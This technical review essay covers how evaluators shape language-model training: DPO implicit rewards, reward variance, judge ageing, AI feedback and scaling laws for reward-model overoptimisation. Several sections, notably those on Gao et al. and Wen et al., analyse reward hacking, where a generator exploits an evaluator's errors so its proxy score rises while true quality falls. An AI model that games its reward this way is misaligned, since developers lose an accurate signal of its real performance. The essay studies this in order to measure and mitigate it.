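The guarantee also covers only the model's certainty, not the quality of its answers. Its target is the final model's own most likely answer, which can change during training, whereas Huang and colleagues at least fix the target as the base model's most likely answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to every prompt with 99.9% probability would satisfy the guarantee almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues describe their result as a safeguard against model collapse, but it doesn't rule out this kind of collapse.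 They acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

The theorem doesn't directly cover the usual form of self-rewarding training, where the model grades its answers under a separate prompt. A log-probability reward always favours what the model already tends to write, so the reward consists entirely of the familiarity bias found in LLM judges. A prompted verdict can favour a different answer. If asked directly whether John Hall or Mary Stone wrote the novel, the model might choose Hall, and training on that verdict would move it away from its most likely answer. This could make the model better or worse, and the proof doesn't apply in either case.

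Fu and colleagues also cite experiments in which self-rewarding models improved quickly and then levelled off, as expected from the shrinking term. But some of those experiments used prompted judges, and gains could level off for many other reasons, such as a judge that can no longer tell the answers apart.

### When the evaluator is simpler than the generator

The no-new-information objection also applies to ordinary RLHF. A reward model contains nothing about people's preferences that wasn't in its training data, and the answers it scores come from the generator. DPO trains the generator directly on the same data, so training a reward model first should not help and might hurt. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that both methods produce the same generator under ideal conditions, where every possible reward model corresponds to exactly one possible generator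 and training finds the best of each.

In practice they found a large difference between offline and online training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from human preference data, using DPO for both versions so that the optimiser couldn't explain the result. The offline version trained on the human-labelled pairs. The online version drew 25 summaries per post from the generator, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same pairs, and used the top and bottom summaries as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training hardly helped, which suggests the benefit didn't come from the volume of generated data.

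Swamy and colleagues propose that the evaluator is easier to learn because it is simpler. In their example of a maze, recognising a successful route only requires knowing where the goal is and checking that the route doesn't cross a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

In a maze of 100 squares with a known layout, there are only 100 possible goals, so a few labelled routes may be enough to identify the right one. A learner that fits directions straight to the labels has to search among $4^{100}$ ways to assign a direction to every square. Once the goal is known, reinforcement learning can work out the directions without more labels. More generally, training a simple evaluator first limits the search to generators that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this two-step method finds the generator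 in this smaller set that best fits the preference data.

The explanation depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. It predicts that the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
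- They rewarded overlap with a human-written reference summary. To judge this, an evaluator would have to know the reference, in which case it could just copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

Both results fit the prediction, but each change did more than close the gap in difficulty between writing and judging. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement of any kind. The reward model in the overlap test may have been too inaccurate to help, and an inaccurate evaluator wouldn't help even if writing were much harder than judging. A separate test provides better support. In that test, reward models much smaller than the generator picked the best of N summaries about as well as larger ones did.

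The argument assumes that people or some other outside source have labelled enough pairs for the evaluator to learn the right standard. It explains how a model can get more out of those labels, so it applies to self-rewarding training only if the model already has a good standard from earlier training. With unlimited labels, the advantage should disappear, because the data would show directly what to write in every situation.

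### The reward inside a DPO-trained model

DPO doesn't train a separate evaluator, but the trained generator can act as one. To see why, take the usual objective for a prompt $x$, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Define a generator

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

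$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the best generator for the reward $r$.

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves the DPO loss. The model's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is 20 times as likely under the model as under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.30, and one that is half as likely has an implicit reward of −0.07. The difference of 0.37 corresponds to a 59% chance that the first answer is preferred.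 Implicit rewards can't be compared between prompts, because they leave out $\beta \log Z(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

Any language model paired with a reference model defines an implicit reward, so a generator can judge its own answers without a judging prompt. Swamy and colleagues used the implicit rewards of their DPO-trained models to choose among each model's own summaries. This improved the win rate, but a separate reward model trained on the same data ranked the summaries significantly better.

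They explain the difference with the same simplicity argument. An implicit reward is built from a probability for every token, so learning it means learning the generator. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes this.

### Judging without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the model almost never produces a correct answer. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct answers to prompt $x$, and suppose the implicit reward must separate correct from incorrect answers by at least $\delta$. A model can achieve this while satisfying

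$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

One such model multiplies the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and $\delta$ equals $\beta$. The new model solves it only about 2.7 times in a billion attempts, but its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. The implicit reward depends on how much more likely an answer is than it was under the reference model, and an answer can become much more likely while still being extremely rare.

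The multiplier can be very large, however. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 3, it is $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion. A model that scored every correct answer above every incorrect one by that margin would solve the one-in-a-billion problem almost every time. So a model can judge accurately but still rarely generate correct answers only if the margin is small compared with $\beta$ or correct answers are even rarer. A small margin is enough for accurate ranking, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

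Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether training produces such a model. These cycles are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route only requires confirming that each step follows an existing link, but no known method can efficiently find a Hamiltonian cycle in every network. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the right route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, which has a separate scoring layer. The model with the implicit reward didn't generate a single correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data.

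The experiment is good evidence against the idea that an implicit reward is inaccurate because the model must also learn to generate. But it only tested how the implicit reward ranks pairs that the researchers supplied, not how it scores wrong routes that a generator finds while training against it.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to wording. An explicit reward model scores an internal vector $h$ that summarises the prompt and the whole answer. If training changes only the scoring layer, one update on a chosen and a rejected answer changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

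$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

The score rises if the new answer's vector is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the score usually rises for a paraphrase of the chosen answer too.

An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability takes probability from others. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, "Certainly" may become less likely, which lowers the implicit reward of a good paraphrase that begins with it. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed internal vectors, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward never does better than chance on pairs of tokens absent from its training data. An explicit reward model can rank the answers in these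 pairs correctly if the vectors capture the relevant meaning.

They found an extreme case of this in a controlled experiment. They wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, and trained small models to prefer agreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards were both perfectly accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, so they nearly always scored disagreement higher.

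The results with ordinary preference data were more mixed. The table gives average accuracy for six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
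| Mathematics | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Sensitivity to wording explains the second and fifth rows well, but not why implicit rewards trained on chat were 10 points better on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models also held for a trained judge that reads an answer and scores it by the judge's probability of saying "Yes". The weakness therefore seems to come from using the probability of the answer itself as the score, and doesn't necessarily affect a model that judges its answers under a separate prompt.

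Razin and colleagues accept that the relative ease of judging may explain why reinforcement learning often produces better generators than DPO, but they reject it as an explanation for why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately. Swamy and colleagues had used that lower accuracy as evidence for their hypothesis, so their case now depends more on the two-word and overlap tests. Sensitivity to wording could also explain part of DPO's disadvantage, although it doesn't obviously predict that the disadvantage would disappear for two-word summaries.

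### Where human preference comes in

The sharpening and self-rewarding theorems contain no term for what people want. If a model's most likely job application letter is formal, sharpening makes its letters more formal, whatever the recruiter prefers. Huang and colleagues could check their assumption on mathematics problems, which have answer keys, but they have no comparable evidence for letters.

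The other two analyses treat human preference as a set of existing labels. Razin and colleagues' theorem starts from a given set of correct answers, and their experiments measure agreement with existing labels. Swamy and colleagues measure how well a generator fits the preference data, and use GPT-4o to compare the summaries. They also warn that pooling different raters' preferences can produce circular preferences, which a Bradley-Terry reward can't represent. So a simple evaluator might be easy to learn but still misrepresent the preferences of the people who labelled its training data.

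## Why a more accurate evaluator is not always a better teacher

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs, which is how often it scores the better answer $y_w$ above the worse one $y_l$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[\,r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)\,\big]$$

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0. Accuracy also leaves out the generator being trained, because benchmark pairs usually come from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, because of these omissions, a generator can learn very slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model.

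### Reward variance

The quantity they add is reward variance, which measures how much an evaluator's scores differ across the answers a particular generator is likely to write to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the generator $\pi$.

To see why it matters, take a simplified generator with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer, where raising the number makes the answer more likely. The slope that reinforcement learning follows (without a KL penalty) is

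$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the generator's average score. If every likely answer scores close to the average, every update is small. A rare answer may score far above the average, but then $\pi(y)$ is tiny.

For ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including real quality, is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the slope, which keeps the slope from steepening quickly after a slow start. The bound also depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and in theory this sensitivity could grow enough during training to compensate for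 low variance.

They then prove that, for any simplified generator of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate evaluator that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it gets only 0.2% of pairs right, but the generator soon learns the good answer if it already produces that answer fairly often. The proof shows that such evaluators exist, not that accurate evaluators tend to be slow. In a more general version of the theorem, both fast and slow evaluators exist at almost any level of accuracy.

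The best evaluator also depends on the generator's starting point. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to one good answer and −1 to everything else. If a generator writes that answer with probability $p$, the reward variance is $4p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.64 for a generator that writes the answer 20% of the time, but only 0.000004 for one that writes it once in a million attempts. A second evaluator that rewards a different good answer could train the second generator quickly and be useless for the first.

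### An example with three answers

Suppose a generator has three possible answers to a prompt, and we can train it with evaluator A or evaluator B.

| Answer | Starting probability | Real quality | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Middle | 40% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B swaps the top two. A's average score is 0.506 and its variance is about 0.00004. B's average is 0.49 and its variance is about 0.24.

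By the slope formula, A pushes the best answer up by $0.1 \times (0.52 - 0.506)$, or 0.0014. B pushes it up by $0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.49)$, or 0.041, nearly 30 times as much, even though B wrongly ranks it second. Average real quality initially rises about 80 times faster under B, mostly because the generator moves away from the worst answer.

Training with B makes the best answer slightly more likely at first. Once the worst answer is rare, further training only reinforces B's mistake, and the middle answer gradually replaces the best one. The next table gives the average real quality that training with each evaluator eventually reaches under different methods.

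| Method | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Without a KL penalty and with unlimited time, B's error halves the quality that training can reach. With the penalty, B is the better teacher even in the long run. The ideal generator then multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A's scores are so close together that this raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst by a factor of only 1.22, so training with A would barely change the generator.

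Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem for this prompt. But a reward model normally has one scale for all prompts, and A may already give widely spaced scores on others. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the rewards didn't change their results. They suggest that when the reward variance is low, noise from sampling a limited number of answers may dominate the updates, and scaling amplifies that noise too.

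Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the narrow gaps between A's scores do no harm. The best answer appears among eight samples 57% of the time, and A picks it whenever it does. B picks the middle answer whenever it appears, which is 98% of the time. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate evaluator is always optimal for best-of-N, because it always picks the best of the available candidates.

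### Training with a perfectly accurate evaluator

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth for preferences. They trained five new reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs written by the generator. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks the responses to any prompt. After putting all the evaluators on a common overall scale, they used each one to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows three of the five new reward models and both versions of ArmoRM.

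| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened evaluator raised real quality, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than less accurate evaluators did. Early in training, even the original ArmoRM raised quality more slowly than one of its imperfect copies did, although quality was measured by ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, quality under the imperfect evaluators levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Models trained with the perfectly accurate evaluators also drifted less from the starting model to reach a given quality.

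After the first epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in real quality at 0.83. Accuracy, measured on both kinds of answers, correlated at −0.40, and an average of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These figures cover only six evaluators, one of them designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy isn't a general finding. The correlation for variance alone isn't very stable either, since it fell to 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, while the correlation for the average was still 0.89.

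They then used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. The best teacher differed from one generator to another. The scores from the reward model that ranked lowest on RewardBench had the highest variance for every generator. Training with it raised those scores the most, but real quality didn't rise to match. High variance also makes a generator learn an evaluator's mistakes faster.

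### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's scores seems to remove the problem. If we use the exact averages for the three-answer example, the results are:

| Answer | A, after dividing | B, after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| Best | 2.11 | 0.84 |

A now pushes the best answer up 2.5 times as hard as B does, and real quality initially rises only about 10% more slowly under A than under B. In practice, GRPO uses small groups, and a group of eight contains no copy of the best answer 43% of the time. The two evaluators then produce identical updates, because both score the middle answer above the worst. B's error remains, so the generator trained on B still ends up writing the middle answer.

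So the argument against A fails under GRPO, at least when A's scores contain no noise. The same division would largely undo the flattening of ArmoRM, since a factor of 0.001 applied to every answer to a prompt cancels out. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, a similar method that compares each answer's score with those of the other sampled answers but doesn't divide by their spread. They also used GRPO to compare public reward models, but not to test the flattened evaluator.

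Real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to quality, such as wording. Suppose this adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. Only about 31% of the variance in A's scores then reflects differences in the answers' quality, compared with more than 99.9% for B. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the error along with the signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

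Some developers have therefore removed the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved the quality and variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 about the same effect as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In its diagnostic run, a 7-billion-parameter model improved faster without the division.

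The case for dividing by the standard deviation of the scores is stronger when answers are either right or wrong. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that the division acts as an adaptive step size in that setting. For open-ended writing, GRPO's division can compensate for closely spaced scores if the evaluator is perfectly accurate, but real evaluators make errors, which do more damage when scores are close together. Developers who drop the division to avoid amplifying noise again rely on the evaluator to score answers far enough apart.

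### How well accuracy predicts training results

An earlier study had already found that accuracy is only a rough guide. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the preference oracle while the other nine acted as imperfect evaluators, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against each evaluator and measured how much of the possible gain it achieved:

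$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the oracle's average score, $\pi_0$ is the starting generator, $\pi$ is the generator optimised against the imperfect evaluator, and $\pi^*$ is the one optimised against the oracle. If the score starts at 2 and reaches 5 after optimising against the evaluator, but 6 after optimising against the oracle, the result is 0.75.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Evaluators with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

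Even these moderate correlations may be partly due to reward variance. If 10% of the labels on clear-cut pairs are reversed, the ideal Bradley-Terry score gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If 40% are reversed, it is about 0.4. The less accurate evaluators therefore probably gave a narrower range of scores, and the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of variance. Random reversals are also less harmful than the errors of real evaluators, which may consistently favour a phrase or a style.

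Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy should predict if an evaluator's score were real quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. At accuracy $a$, each extra point of score then brings an average of

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

points of real quality (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14). This gives 0.21 at 65% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. Their best-of-N results included clear exceptions to this relationship, so accuracy alone didn't reliably predict reward hacking.

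An obvious remedy, measuring accuracy on the generator's own answers, had mixed results for Wen and colleagues. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more. The most informative pairs contained one of the highest-ranked answers and one from the middle for PPO, and a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so the generator soon produces mostly high-ranking answers. The choice of pairs matters for Evaluator B because its only error is on the pair that determines where training ends.

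### RewardBench 2 and the generator's lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder accuracy test and checked it against actual uses of reward models. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the evaluator must pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

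One part of the test does measure the distance between scores. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin wider than the spread among the correct answers. A model that scores "red" far above "green" has high reward variance, but training on its scores would teach the generator to always say "red".

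To test best-of-N selection, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it rated highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a 0.87 correlation with the average benchmark scores of the answers they picked. Scores on the factual accuracy questions were the best predictor, and scores on the mathematics questions were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

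They then trained the same Tulu model using PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and an existing version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models that matched the generator and scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised it to about the DPO version's level. Above a fairly low threshold, a reward model's accuracy made little difference to how well the trained model performed.

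The results were much worse when the reward model came from another lineage, such as one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, or when it was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the generator at all. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap between lineages, although Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their post-training.

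Poor ranking of Tulu's initial answers probably doesn't explain why some reward models did badly in PPO. Tulu also wrote the answers for the best-of-N test, and RewardBench 2 scores still predicted results well there, even for those reward models. The cause may be how widely these reward models space their scores, or how they score the new kinds of answers Tulu writes as training changes it. The PPO results can't distinguish between these explanations.

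Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model. The advice is sensible given their results, but 17 runs with one generator don't show how often differences in lineage between the reward model and the generator cause problems in other setups.

### How trained judges age

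A judge that works well with today's generator may not work well with its successor. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers to mathematics problems. The answers came from older generators, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. They were paired so that each pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same generator. The researchers used three training methods: imitation of correct judgements, DPO on correct and incorrect judgements, and a combination of the two.

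All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Mistakes by stronger generators may be harder for any judge to spot, so this drop alone doesn't show that the judges were outdated. A better test is to compare judges on the same newer answers, where those trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than those trained on older ones. The gain was small for judges trained only by imitation and larger for those trained with the other two methods.

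Singh and colleagues report that larger judges gain more from retraining with DPO, but the results in their figures don't support this. The 24-billion-parameter judge gained 4.4 points, while the two 8-billion-parameter judges gained 4.3 and 7.0.

Retraining from scratch may not be necessary. After further training on newer answers, two of the three older DPO judges came within a point of judges trained only on newer answers, and the third remained 3.3 points behind. Judges trained on newer answers were also reasonably accurate on older ones, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges they would replace.

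New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new generators did. Judges were less accurate on answers to questions they had never seen than on fresh answers to questions from their training data in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points. They may have learned the solutions to particular problems, which would help them mark new attempts at those problems but not at others. This could also contribute to the prompt mismatch in the PPO runs, although a reward model for open-ended writing has no fixed solutions to memorise.

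Singh and colleagues measured only accuracy and didn't train any generators with these judges. Since reward models with very different scores on RewardBench 2 gave similar PPO results, losing a few points of accuracy might not matter much. It would matter more if the additional errors were mostly on the best answers the generator can write.

An evaluator can also become outdated during a training run, even though its weights don't change. In the three-answer example, B initially ranks 86% of the generator's pairs of different answers correctly. Once the generator stops producing the worst answer, the only such pair left is the middle and best answers, which B ranks wrongly. Retraining the evaluator on the generator's latest answers could reveal the error, provided the labels come from someone who can recognise the best answer.

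## Training experiments with a separate judge

The cheapest way to label a generator's latest answers is to ask another language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that labeling a comparison costs about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human rater. They also tested whether training a generator on a model's labels works as well as training it on people's.

The generator was Google's PaLM 2 Extra-Small. A reward model of the same size learned either from existing human labels or from labels by the much larger PaLM 2 Large, which judged each pair of responses in both orders. The rest of the training was nearly identical, and people then compared the finished models.

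| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

For a third task, harmless dialogue, raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless. The share marked harmless was 88% for the generator trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

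Both trained generators wrote longer summaries than the starting model, about 160 characters against 132, and raters may prefer longer summaries regardless of quality. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length the win rates would have been 59% for the generator trained on AI labels and 61% for the one trained on human labels. More than half of the apparent improvement may therefore come from length, but the two kinds of label still produce similar results.

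People rated the finished models about equally, even though the AI labels produced less accurate reward models. The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 79.3% of held-out human preferences between summaries, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. This test favours the human labels because the held-out preferences came from the same dataset. Some of the extra accuracy may reflect the tastes of that dataset's raters, which the people who compared the finished models may not have shared.

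The results with a weaker labeller are more surprising. PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the generator, agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. In 56% of pairs it picked the same position both times when the answers swapped places. Yet people preferred the generator trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, and at equal length the estimate was 59%, the same as with the larger labeller. Averaging the two orders removes much of the position bias, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs can average out random mistakes, as happened when Medium trained Small. (In a further dialogue experiment, one checkpoint served as both judge and starting generator.)

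A test of two labeling prompts for PaLM 2 Large suggests the opposite. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time under one prompt and 78.0% under the other. Raters preferred the generator trained on the labels with higher agreement 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length, but the reward model used to train that generator was less accurate than the other, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Two training runs are too few to settle the matter, but they fit the RewardBench 2 experiments, in which a reward model's accuracy mattered little above a fairly low threshold.

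### Feedback or a better teacher

AI feedback may work mainly because the judge is a better model than the one whose answers the generator first learned to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines this possibility. At the time, open models commonly learned from GPT-3.5's answers first and GPT-4's preferences second. Sharma and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the example answers instead.

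The experiments used base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the feedback condition, each model was first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. This produced a higher win rate than imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts, often by more than 10 points. But imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts, with no feedback, worked as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

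Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile for quality and a weak student's around the 40th. Training on accurate preferences between the student's own answers can only make the best of them more likely, while training the student to imitate the teacher brings it to the teacher's level. In the real experiments, each preference pair also contained an answer from the teacher, but when the teacher was GPT-3.5, the judge still rarely had a GPT-4-quality answer to prefer.

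The model that supplied the preferences was always the final judge as well. This should favour training on feedback, since the generator is scored by the same preferences it was trained on. It may also favour imitation, because a student model that has picked up GPT-4's style benefits from preference leakage when GPT-4 judges it. We can't tell which advantage is larger, and people might have ranked the two methods differently.

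The same explanation could apply to the summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The starting model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred the summaries of the generator trained on AI labels to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. Even PaLM 2 Extra-Small may summarise better than the average Reddit user. To find out how much the feedback itself contributed, Lee and colleagues would have needed to train another generator to imitate the labeller's own summaries.

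Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People can easily prefer a detailed answer that they would find tiring to write, so their preferences can favor more detail than their example answers contain. Imitation also doesn't help the developer of the strongest available model, who has no better source of answers to copy.

### Optimising against a gold-standard model

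Lee and colleagues chose their final checkpoints partly by reading samples and partly by asking another language model, so their results don't show what happens when optimisation goes on too long. Measuring that with human raters would require new ratings at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by using a model instead. Their gold standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of the generator's answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold standard.

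The gold standard's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the change in gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the evaluator. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, best-of-N reaches its peak gain of 1 at $d = 2$, and the gain falls back to zero at $d = 4$. The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so this peak would come at about 148 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

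Larger reward models and more labels both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

A 6-billion-parameter generator did not exploit the reward model more thoroughly than the smaller one did, although a more capable generator might be expected to. It gained less from the same reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its gold score and its reward-model score was also about the same.

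DPO also leads to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard for DPO and similar methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

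### How much optimisation the labels can support

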